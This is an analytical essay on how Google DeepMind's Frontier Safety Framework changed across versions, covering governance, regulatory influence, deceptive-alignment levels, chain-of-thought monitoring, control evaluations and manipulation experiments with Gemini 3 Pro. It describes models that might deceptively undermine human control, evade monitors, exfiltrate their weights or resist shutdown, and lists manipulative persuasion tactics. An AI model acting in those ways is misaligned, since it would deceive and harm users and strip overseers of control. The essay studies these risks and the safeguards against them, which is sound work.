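Google DeepMind first named specific councils in v2.0. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. The company gave three examples: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Because these were only examples, it could send a plan to just one of them. But it did give the AGI Safety Council the specific job of periodically reviewing how the company was implementing the framework.

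All three names were gone by v3.0. V3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, which the company lists among its improvements. The section describes the internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but names no body or official.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI member who welcomed the tracked levels thought this section lacked detail. It leaves out who makes which decision, who can block a release, and what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer also thought external accountability was still limited, because the company does not specify when it will consult outside experts or what information it will give them. Anthropic, by comparison, had said it would seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

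A later reorganisation at Google made the missing names more important. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles public policy and lobbying. Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Readers of v3.1 cannot tell whether this team has any part in the framework's reviews, so they cannot tell whether the move affected those reviews.

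The complaint that v3.1 replaced a yearly "update" with a yearly "review" is weaker. In v3.0, Google DeepMind said it would update the framework at least once a year, but the process it described was to assess the document first and then decide whether to change it. V3.1 describes almost the same process more accurately, and requiring a sound policy to be rewritten every year would not make anyone safer. Both yearly commitments are also firmer than the "periodically" in the first two editions.

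### Where the later editions are stricter

V3.0 tightened the rules for release considerably, which critics who focus on pausing can miss. V2.0 required an approved safety case only before "general availability", which excluded releases with significant restrictions on who could use a model or how. Google DeepMind could therefore have given a dangerous model to a large group of selected customers without an approved safety case. In v3.0, it extended the requirement to all external deployments, and to large internal ones at the ML R&D levels.

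V3.1 changed "large scale" internal deployments to "high-risk" ones, which the company defines as uses that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security systems or automating AI research. The new wording covers a small team doing something dangerous, which the old wording might have missed, but it may also exempt a model that thousands of employees use for harmless work. It is tied more closely to risk, but it relies on the company's judgment of what is dangerous rather than on the number of users, which can be counted.

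Another apparent loophole is limited by a condition. Google DeepMind can skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, but only if a governance body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level.

The acceptance rules also became firmer. In v3.0, a model that had reached a critical level posed an acceptable risk "if, for example" certain conditions held. Read literally, this let the company accept a model on grounds it had not written down. V3.1 has a similar list without "for example", so the company now has to defend its decision on the listed grounds. It can still use its judgement in applying these conditions, especially on security, where it may decide that its existing measures are adequate.

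The largest addition is the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For models below the critical level, v3.0 relied on the company's ordinary safety practices. A model at the tracked level now needs targeted safeguards, and a governance body must accept the remaining risk before any external release. The GovAI member thought other companies should consider doing the same and judged v3.1 a "meaningful improvement" overall.

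The tracked level has gaps beyond the unclear line between "significant" and "severe". The company recommends security levels only for critical levels, and in v3.1 it raised the one for weapons to a new Security Level 2+. It also sets alert thresholds only for critical levels. It will use early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to the tracked level, but it has not defined a result that would require it to prepare before the model gets there.

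v3.1 also has no tracked level for cyberattacks, although the abandoned cyber-autonomy level would have been an obvious candidate. If Google DeepMind removed that level because attacks on poorly defended organisations fell short of severe harm, the tracked levels in v3.1 were meant for that kind of risk. The company says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

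## The case that summits and laws drove the revisions

Google DeepMind published v1.0 four days before the Seoul summit, v2.0 a week before the next summit in Paris, and v3.0 seven weeks after new EU duties began. This timing suggests a third explanation for the revisions: the company set its deadlines around outside events and took much of its vocabulary from them, regardless of what it was learning from its own tests.

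### The promises made in Seoul

The commitments that Google signed in Seoul went well beyond publishing a framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to:

- set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and explain how it would avoid crossing them
- not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds
- release details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

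Google DeepMind already had thresholds when Google signed, and in v2.0 it matched the misuse levels to security levels just before the deadline. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the release came ahead of the Paris summit. Cohere's framework also dates from February 2025, and METR (2025) included it in a list that March.

But the deadline explains the date of v2.0 better than it explains the contents. Google DeepMind weakened its promise not to develop or deploy a model it could not make safe, whereas a rewrite meant to satisfy the Seoul commitments would presumably have strengthened that promise. None of the terms that Freshfields listed required a section on deceptive alignment, either.

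Signatories could also easily miss the deadline. Twenty companies signed the commitments, but METR counted only twelve with published policies in December 2025, so at least eight signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. And Google DeepMind set its early 2025 target for implementing v1.0 before Google signed the commitments in Seoul, although it may have known what the governments were about to ask for.

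The company's executives gave Semafor a different reason for the revision. Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance, said models were now gaining new abilities from the computing power used when they run, as well as from training. He also expected more agents, which use tools and carry out tasks for people, and said tests and safeguards had to change as a result.

This could explain why v2.0 dropped the testing schedule based on effective compute, a change the company never explained. Effective compute mainly measures what goes into training a model, so it can miss a large gain from letting the same model reason for longer. Lue didn't mention the schedule, but if this was the reason, the company dropped it because of something the whole field had learned since May 2024.

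### The EU Code and v3.0

The evidence for outside influence is much better for v3.0. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the Code was published on 10 July 2025 and lists Google as a signatory to all of it, whereas xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that Google was among the first 26 signatories.

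The Act's duties for general-purpose models began the next day. The Commission would start enforcing them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from IDPC, a Maltese regulator.

The safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, covers only models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage. The experts who led the drafting gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model the chapter covers.

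Signatories to the Code must adopt a safety and security framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind had covered the first three in some form in v2.0, and in v3.0 it added the fourth under the same name the Code uses. Other parts of v3.0 also moved closer to the Code.

| Subject | v2.0 (February 2025) | EU Code (July 2025) | v3.0 (September 2025) |
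|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risks | "powerful capabilities" | "high-impact capabilities" | "high-impact capabilities" |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Review of a safety case | "Systemic risk acceptance criteria" | "Risk acceptance criteria" |
| How safeguards might fail | No list | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |
| Learning from models already released | "red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "Post-market monitoring" | "Post-market monitoring" |
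| Assessing the framework itself | "periodically" | Every 12 months, or sooner if its adequacy is "materially undermined" | At least once a year, or sooner if its adequacy is "materially undermined" |

Two teams are much less likely to independently list the same three ways for a safeguard to fail, in the same order, than to both decide to review a policy every year. Google DeepMind also used the phrase "systemic risk" in v3.0 when describing what its regular assessment of the framework would examine. In the post announcing v3.0, Flynn and colleagues warned of misaligned models interfering with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, and the Code defines loss of control with the same three verbs. Their post mentions neither the Code nor the AI Act.

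Google DeepMind's staff had clearly read the Code closely. It is harder to say how much the Code changed the company's practice, because some of the new language describes what the company was already doing. For example, the company had already planned in v2.0 to keep reviewing its safeguards after release, so "post-market monitoring" is partly a new name for this step. The manipulation level and the written criteria for accepting a risk are more substantial additions.

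v3.0 also falls short of the Code in several places. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but Google DeepMind removed the numerical thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research that it had set in v2.0. The Code also requires criteria for accepting loss-of-control risks. Google DeepMind called its misalignment levels illustrative and gave no such criteria for them, though its ML R&D levels may cover part of the same risk.

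METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write if it started mainly from the Code. It includes estimates of when the developer will reach higher risk tiers, an outline of internal responsibilities, and access for independent evaluators. V3.0 lacks the first two, and Google DeepMind says only that it may consider external evaluations where appropriate.

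These gaps don't prove that Google was ignoring the Code, because the company may have told the EU's AI Office things that it left out of v3.0. Signatories have to give the office their full framework but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

Google's signature is also relevant to the complaint that the company stopped promising to pause. Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market. This condition is firmer than what v1.0 said about a hold, and Google accepted it in Europe the same summer that Google DeepMind removed the hold from its own framework. Google still decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, but someone reading only v3.0 would think the company had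 retreated further than it had.

### Governance, security and definitions in v3.1

By the time Google DeepMind published v3.1 in April 2026, California's SB 53 had also taken effect. The law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes their catastrophic-risk thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The tracked and critical levels in v3.1 fit that description, but the law doesn't require multiple tiers. Google DeepMind also added Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework to the documents it cites at the start of v3.1, so it had at least looked at how a rival was responding to the law.

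The new governance section is closer to the Code. Signatories must define responsibilities for managing risk "across all levels of the organisation", and Google DeepMind now says it has allocated them "across all levels of the organization". But the Code also requires a framework to describe how the developer allocates these responsibilities. It suggests, for example, that a committee should oversee the process and that an executive who does not run research or products should monitor it. Google DeepMind used the Code's wording in v3.1 but included none of these details.

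The security changes follow the Code in more detail. Signatories must say which attackers they are protecting their models against, including insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on an attack. In v3.1, Google DeepMind introduced Security Level 2+ to deal with insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Its example measures include background checks and inspecting training data for signs of tampering, which are both also in the Code.

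In its glossary, Google DeepMind now treats different versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. In guidelines on the AI Act that METR quoted, the Commission likewise counts everything a developer builds from one large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The definition matters because a new version of an existing model can sometimes skip the full assessment that a new model needs.

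The simpler check on new versions of a model is one of the better examples of learning from experience, but the Code also gave the company a reason to write the check down. Signatories must carry out "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life, at points that the developer must specify and justify. Experience may well have shaped how the company carries out the check.

The five-step risk process draws less on the Code. In v3.0, the company closely followed the Code's order, which is to identify a risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable, and mitigate it if necessary. In v3.1, it identifies the risk, assesses it without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses what remains, and then decides whether to accept it. It calls the risks measured in the two assessments "inherent" and "residual", which are standard terms in corporate risk management. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier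 Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI member, says the new structure makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations.

In v3.1, Google DeepMind replaced the phrase "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk". This could mean that the company was moving away from the EU's language. But under the Act, a systemic risk is one with a significant impact on the EU market, which may be a lower bar than the severe harm that defines a critical capability level. The company may instead have added tracked levels, which cover significant harm, to extend its framework down to the law's threshold. This is speculative, but it would help explain why the company added them in 2026 and not earlier.

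SB 53 may also have made the company more cautious about what it promises. Once a law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, the developer can be penalised for breaking any specific promise in it. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer a yearly "review" to a yearly "update", or to put off choosing safeguards until a model reaches a capability level. If so, some of the loosening that critics complain about was a response to regulation.

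### How far the rules explain the changes

The dates alone are weak evidence that summits and laws drove the revisions. Between May 2024 and August 2026 there were three summits, a new Californian law, and separate dates on which the EU's duties began and became enforceable, so almost any edition would have come out near one of them. The timing of v3.1 doesn't match these events very well. It came out two months after the third summit, held in New Delhi, and more than three months before the EU could enforce its rules on new models. It also came out more than three months after California's law, SB 53, took effect, so if that law required the new governance section, Google added it late.

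Some changes also came before the rules. Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI as future work in May 2024, months before the Commission appointed the people who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter. It published its misalignment levels in February 2025, while they were still drafting the chapter. Other parts of the framework go beyond the Code, which does not require a separate risk domain for AI research or a second, lower set of thresholds.

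Google also influenced the rules. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said it appreciated the chance to comment on the text and thought the final version was better for innovation than the first, though it still worried that the rules could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. The drafters said they had used feedback from developers in several rounds of revision, and the Code defines "best practice" as what the developers of the most advanced models accept as best.

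The Code requires developers to define risk tiers by what a model can do, and v1.0 of the framework already had this basic design. The Code may therefore be following the companies on this point. That explanation is weaker for wording that was absent from v2.0 and appeared in v3.0, two months after the final Code. Google could have suggested some of those phrases to the drafters, but there is no public sign that it did, and a term like "post-market monitoring" sounds much more like a regulator's than a research laboratory's.

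### What other developers did

If the Code caused the changes in v3.0, other signatories should have made similar ones. METR's December 2025 comparison of the risks covered by twelve developers' policies allows a rough test. Seven of the twelve had signed the safety chapter (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). Of those seven, METR listed only Google's policy as covering manipulation. The only other developer it listed as covering manipulation was NVIDIA, which has not signed the Code.

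This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that every company copies each new rule into its policy. Google DeepMind responded differently, perhaps because it was already interested in persuasion.

But the comparison has a weakness. Some of the policies may have predated the Code, as Cohere's probably did. More importantly, the GovAI member reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had put their legal obligations into separate compliance frameworks, so their main policies could stay much the same while they made the required changes elsewhere. Google apparently used one document for both purposes, so the effects of regulation would be easier to see in its framework even if all three companies had changed their practices equally.

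## Why levels for deceptive alignment were added and then recast

A developer can train a model to behave well in every test and still not know what goals it has learned. If those goals conflicted with the developer's, and the model understood that revealing them would lead to correction, it might cooperate only as long as doing so served those goals. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. In v2.0, Google DeepMind used the term more broadly, for any AI system deliberately undermining human control. It took no position on how likely this was, but wanted to be prepared.

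Google DeepMind designed the filters and security in v1.0 to stop dangerous people. Neither helps much if the model itself is the danger, because the model can do harm without a harmful request and is already inside the company's systems, possibly months before release. Google DeepMind defined even the autonomy domain in terms of "potential misuse". Dragan and colleagues described the framework as a complement to the company's alignment research, which trains models to act in line with human values. The company was therefore trying to prevent misalignment, but its framework included no plan for what to do if that failed.

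Critics noticed this at once. Stein-Perlman's *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024) pointed out that v1.0 left unclear whether "deployment" included use inside the company, where much of the risk might arise if a lab used AI to develop more AI. Google DeepMind staff replied in the comments that the term normally meant external deployment. They said they had started with deliberate misuse because they expected it to appear first, and agreed that misaligned AI would need more work.

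### Two levels and two safety cases

In v2.0, Google DeepMind based its new levels on instrumental reasoning, which is the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal. It was concerned with two abilities that such reasoning makes possible:

- **Situational awareness** is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running.
- **Stealth** is the ability to get around basic oversight.

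A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

The company expected to rely on one of two safety cases. The simpler one is that the model is below Level 1 and so can't do much to undermine control. Once a model reaches Level 1, the company can argue that an automated monitor would catch it misbehaving. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and looks for signs that the model is working against its operators. This argument requires a control evaluation, in which testers check whether the monitor would work against a model that was trying to undermine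 control.

Suppose Google uses a model to write code for its own systems. If tests show that the model understands little about its setting and cannot avoid basic checks, the first argument is enough. If its successor does much better on those tests, the company adds a monitor and tests the monitor too. If the monitor no longer passes its control evaluation with a third model, neither argument works, and that model has reached Level 2.

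The best feature of the design is that neither argument depends on knowing the model's goals. A deceptive model would try to look well-intentioned, so evidence of good intentions is hard to trust. Shah and Farquhar say that an alignment test robust to deception would be hugely important but seems "very intractable". Testing what a model can do is also difficult, but it doesn't require the company to take the model's apparent motives at face value.

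But Level 2 differs from the other critical levels, which describe something a model can do. A model reaches Level 2 when the company no longer has a good argument that the model is safe. A better monitor would therefore delay Level 2. A model could also reach it without becoming more capable, if a design change meant that it no longer reasoned in words people could read. Shah and Farquhar say that the company needs to prepare for this possibility.

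Google DeepMind had no safeguard for Level 2. In its table of mitigations, it wrote "Future work" and added that research was under way. In the accompanying post, it said that it did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much better at instrumental reasoning. The general rules in v2.0 allowed the company to put such a model on hold when the available safeguards were inadequate. In v3.0, the company no longer mentioned a pause, though it kept its aim of informing governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

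### Why the levels appeared in February 2025

In v1.0, Google DeepMind already planned to cover misaligned AI and said this might need "new evaluations and control mitigations", both of which it added in v2.0.

The idea behind the control evaluations also predated v1.0. Google DeepMind illustrated the term with a paper from December 2023, five months before it published that version. The company may have become more convinced by the idea in the meantime.

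The decision to rely on written reasoning is a better example of learning. Shah and Farquhar recall that about two years before their July 2026 summary, monitoring became a priority for experiments because Google DeepMind might soon need it. The prevailing opinion then was that a model's chain of thought wasn't worth using because it is often "unfaithful", meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They thought this was mainly true of easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. On a hard task, the model needs the written steps to get the answer right, so they have to contain useful information. Seriously undermining a developer's control would presumably be a hard task.

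The team later found experimental support for this argument, and Shah and Farquhar believe their work helped to change opinion in the field. If the argument is right, what a model writes will contain the relevant information, though people may not understand it. The argument is still a specific reason for choosing one safeguard over another, and the company explained most of its revisions in less detail.

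According to the 2024 summary by Shah and colleagues, the team was revising its whole approach to technical safety and mapping out how misalignment could lead to harm while the company was piloting v1.0. The team expected to need monitoring, among other things, and hoped to use control methods to judge whether such safeguards worked. The result was *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which came out two months after v2.0 and sets out two lines of defence against misalignment. The developer first tries to build an aligned model through better oversight and training. It then adds monitoring and access controls, which can limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The deceptive alignment section in v2.0 is essentially an early version of the second line.

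Public positioning probably affected how the company described the new section more than its decision to write it. Google DeepMind called the approach "industry leading" in its February 2025 post, but described the section as "exploratory" and "one possible approach" in the framework itself. Deceptive alignment attracted attention just before the Paris summit, and Semafor mentioned deceptive models near the top of its report on the new edition.

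Shah and Farquhar claim that no rival had a section specifically on misalignment, and in that narrow sense "industry leading" may have been fair. In 2024, though, a reader replying to Stein-Perlman credited OpenAI with spelling out risks beyond misuse, apparently under the heading of model autonomy. By October 2025 any lead was small. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* listed safeguards against misalignment for all three companies it compared. Google DeepMind's list included monitoring and the words "future work", while Anthropic's included an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

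### What changed in v3.0

In September 2025, Google DeepMind kept both levels but said the section was "illustrative only". It left misalignment off its list of risk domains because of the topic's "exploratory nature", and said it would not set criteria for accepting the risk. It also declined to recommend a security level for models that reach these levels, though it had not recommended one in v2.0 either.

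| | v2.0 | v3.0 | v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the first level | Critical level in an "exploratory" section | Critical level, "illustrative only" | Tracked level |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | "an effective mitigation" | "one possible mitigation" | Required if the remaining risk would be unacceptable without it |
| Standard for safe use | Low risk "even if the model were trying" to undermine control | None | Acceptable remaining risk, or a model very unlikely to have dangerous propensities |
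| Second level | Begins where monitoring fails; safeguards left to future work | As in v2.0 | None; the ML R&D levels form the upper tier |

Flynn and colleagues gave a different impression in the announcement, saying that the company had "expanded" the framework to address models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) mentioned shutdown risks in its headline. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company had taken its approach to misalignment "beyond exploratory measures", although v3.0 still has "Exploratory Approach" in the title of its misalignment section.

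The announcement was not false, because the expansion was in the section on ML R&D, but its readers would not learn that the company had downgraded the levels written specifically for misalignment.

### Safety cases for internal use

In v2.0, ML R&D was one of the misuse domains, because someone might steal or misuse a model that could speed up AI research and use it to build other dangerous models. In v3.0, Google DeepMind gave ML R&D its own category and added that ML R&D abilities might indicate a greater capacity to undermine human control, and might tempt developers to deploy models more widely and at higher risk.

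It then required a reviewed safety case before any large internal deployment of a model at either ML R&D level. For example, if a model had substantially sped up AI research, the company could not let thousands of employees use it as a research assistant until a governance body had approved the argument that this was safe.

The suggested safeguards include limiting what the model can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to be aligned. Google DeepMind refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* for details, and the list draws on both lines of defence described there. The company also notes that securing the model's weights protects against "the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". In v1.0, it had discussed security only as protection against people.

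This was a substantial improvement, and the company had seen the need for it long before. In the May 2024 exchange under Stein-Perlman's review, a staff member wrote that the ML R&D levels, like many of the others, would "require thinking about internal deployments". The company took sixteen months to turn that remark into a rule. It already knew that internal use could be dangerous, though it may have learned a good deal in that time about how to write the rule.

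In v2.0, safeguards had to work even if the model was trying to defeat them. In the new safety cases in v3.0, the company may also consider a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, and any record of related incidents. If this evidence suggests that misalignment is unlikely, weaker safeguards can be enough.

One reasonable argument for this is that assuming every model is hostile could be very expensive, and a company that puts effort into aligning its models should be able to count the results when it assesses risk. According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, which would support taking probabilities into account. But a deceptive model is the one most likely to produce misleading evidence about its propensities. Shah and Farquhar expect that their own team's more realistic tests, which use situations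 from actual deployments, could catch early schemers but would probably miss very competent ones.

### Candour or retreat

The most charitable reading of "illustrative only" is that Google DeepMind was being honest about a gap. It had no safeguard for Level 2 and no reliable way to test a model's intentions. Any criteria for accepting the risk might therefore have looked more rigorous than they were, and that false assurance could have been worse than admitting the gap.

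That defence works for Level 2 but not for Level 1, where the company had already proposed a safeguard and a way to test it. In v3.0, it deleted the passage on the two safety cases and control evaluations. It also weakened its description of monitoring and limited the example to internal deployments, whereas v2.0 had referred to high-stakes deployments in general. If the company still believed in the approach, it could have kept the passage and marked it as provisional.

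Immature science can't be the whole explanation either, because Google DeepMind treated manipulation differently in the same edition. It called research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent" and labelled the manipulation level exploratory too, but still recommended a security level for it and applied the same safety case process as for other misuse. The company may have felt more confident there because the safeguards were similar to those it already used for other misuse.

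The change also left a gap between the two sections. A model could have enough stealth and situational awareness to reach Level 1 without accelerating AI research enough to reach an ML R&D level. Under v3.0, the company would have had no stated obligation to do anything about the misalignment risk from such a model.

The company promised less in v3.0, but there is little sign that it did less work on the problem. Its team built tests of both abilities, and the company used them to assess Gemini 3 Pro, whose safety report came out two months after v3.0. Shah and Farquhar also say that their team has worked with Google's security staff to add monitoring to AI agents used inside the company.

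### The tracked level in v3.1

In April 2026, Google DeepMind brought back Level 1 as the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" tracked capability level. The definition is almost word for word the same, but the consequences are firmer. Once a model reaches the level:

- The company carries out periodic assessments of the misalignment risk that remains, looking at the model's propensities, its capabilities and the defences against it.
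- A governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external deployment, or any high-risk internal one.
- If internal use would be too risky without further safeguards, such as monitoring of the chain of thought, the company "will" apply them.

This fills most of the gap that v3.0 left below the ML R&D levels. It also looks more like learning than the earlier changes do, because by then the company had tests for the two abilities the level is named after. A company can better attach obligations to test results once it has tried the tests on real models. This explanation is an inference and does not appear in the change log.

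The standard is still weaker than the one in v2.0. The company can accept the risk if it judges a model "very unlikely" to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm through misalignment, even if its safeguards would not stop a model that had them. This brings back the problem of trusting a model's apparent motives, which the original design avoided. A more cautious rule would require a working monitor regardless of the evidence about propensities.

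The level is also hard for outsiders to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level. The reviewer considers this level arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The phrase "cannot rule out" could make it very strict, because a company that had done no testing could rule out little. But the company decides how much evidence is enough, and version 3.1 of the framework gives no test score or other standard. It also does not say how often "periodic" assessments take place.

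Google DeepMind also, oddly, lowered the seriousness of the level without changing what it describes. In v2.0, a model that might significantly undermine human control posed a risk of severe harm, whereas in v3.1 nearly the same words describe a risk of significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind explains that misalignment risks "may begin to arise" at the tracked level and may become severe at the ML R&D levels. This explanation makes sense if the worst outcomes require a model that can help build its successors. It is less convincing for a model that is very good at cyberattacks, which might do severe harm outside human control without contributing to AI research.

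The reviewer presumes, plausibly, that Google DeepMind merged misalignment with ML R&D because the two involve similar threats and safeguards. But three months after the merger, Shah and Farquhar still described misalignment as distinct from automated AI research, with some overlap.

The distinction matters most for the old Level 2, which v3.1 does not include. That level marked the point at which monitoring stopped working, whereas the ML R&D levels depend on how much AI research a model has accelerated or could automate. A model could reach the old Level 2 well before it reached an ML R&D level, particularly if its reasoning became unreadable. Shah and Farquhar say their team would then probably rely on other methods of AI control, and the team has published a roadmap for them. Under v3.1, the company would have to consider the monitor's failure in its periodic assessments, but it would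 not need a safety case for misalignment until the model reached an ML R&D level.

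## Why a level for harmful manipulation was added

Google DeepMind gave manipulation its own domain in v3.0, with a single critical capability level. The list of future work in v1.0 had included misaligned AI but not manipulation.

### What the level covers

A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as it interacts with people. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. Google DeepMind leaves most of these words undefined.

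On a natural reading, "systematically" means the effect has to be repeatable, which excludes a chatbot that once talks a user into a bad decision, and "substantially" excludes small shifts of opinion. The model has to change both what people think and what they do, so one that won arguments without affecting how anyone voted or spent money would not qualify. The company decides which contexts are high-stakes, and v3.0 does not list them.

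"Additional" means beyond the harm an attacker could cause without generative AI, the same baseline as in the cyber level. "Expected" means the company weights the size of a harm by its likelihood, so a small chance of a disaster can count. There is no numerical threshold for "severe".

The level covers only what happens in conversation with the model. It would not cover someone who used a model to write thousands of fake posts, a more familiar kind of influence campaign, because the people reading the posts would never interact with the model. The level is also limited to misuse, such as a fraudster setting up a chatbot to win victims' trust. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would come under misalignment.

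Google DeepMind called the level exploratory because the research behind it was at an early stage. Its research on cyberattacks was further along. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers. For manipulation, it started from a classification of possible harms and relied on its own experts to judge which high-risk areas were the least far-fetched.

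### Persuasion and manipulation

That classification comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Google DeepMind was referring to this paper when it said in September 2025 that the new level "builds on and operationalizes" earlier work. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

Persuasion here means any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves. Conversations often mix the two. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence that exercise improves health and also shame a client about their body.

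The researchers say manipulation does harm even when it fails, because it interferes with someone's reasoning. They call this a process harm. An outcome harm is the damage that follows from a changed belief or action, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat better and inadvertently set off an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues then mapped six kinds of mechanism by which a model can persuade:

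- building trust and rapport, for instance through flattery
- seeming human
- tailoring what it says to the user
- deceiving people or hiding what it is
- using manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting
- changing how choices appear, for instance by adding a decoy option

They thought generative AI made these more dangerous because a model can adjust its approach with each reply and shift someone's views in small steps over a long period.

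The researchers focused on process harms because, they argued, outcomes depend too much on circumstances. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one person but endanger another who is already underweight. Google DeepMind took its vocabulary and list of harms from the 2024 work but based the level's threshold on outcome harms, explaining that the framework deals with capabilities and therefore looks at outcomes.

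### The experiments

The company published its full method and results six months after it set the level. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards arguing for one side, which served as the baseline without AI. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them of one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" condition, they gave it the same kind of goal without asking for manipulation, and told it not to deceive anyone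 or invent misinformation.

Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it:

- In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real bonus of about $1 on their choice.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

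The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "flipped" if a participant who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. They reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. In finance, for example, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not, while 153 card readers flipped and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

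(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44.

In percentages, 65% flipped after talking to the model and 35% after reading the cards.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards. Brackets mark results that the researchers could not clearly distinguish from 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
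|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20 / 1.16) | (1.07 / 1.05) |
| Gave up or staked money | (1.25 / 1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16 / 1.02) |

The model was much better than the cards at changing minds about investments, moderately better on policy, and hardly better on health. Without explicit steering, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views about supplements. Its effect on behaviour was smaller than its effect on beliefs. In finance, 62% of participants staked some of their bonus after talking to an explicitly steered model, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

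Some of the variation probably comes from the cards. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and these changed more minds than the cards on other subjects did. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The results also differed by country. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to act on their views about health and policy, even though fewer of them had strengthened those views. This supports measuring behaviour separately from belief, as the level's definition implies.

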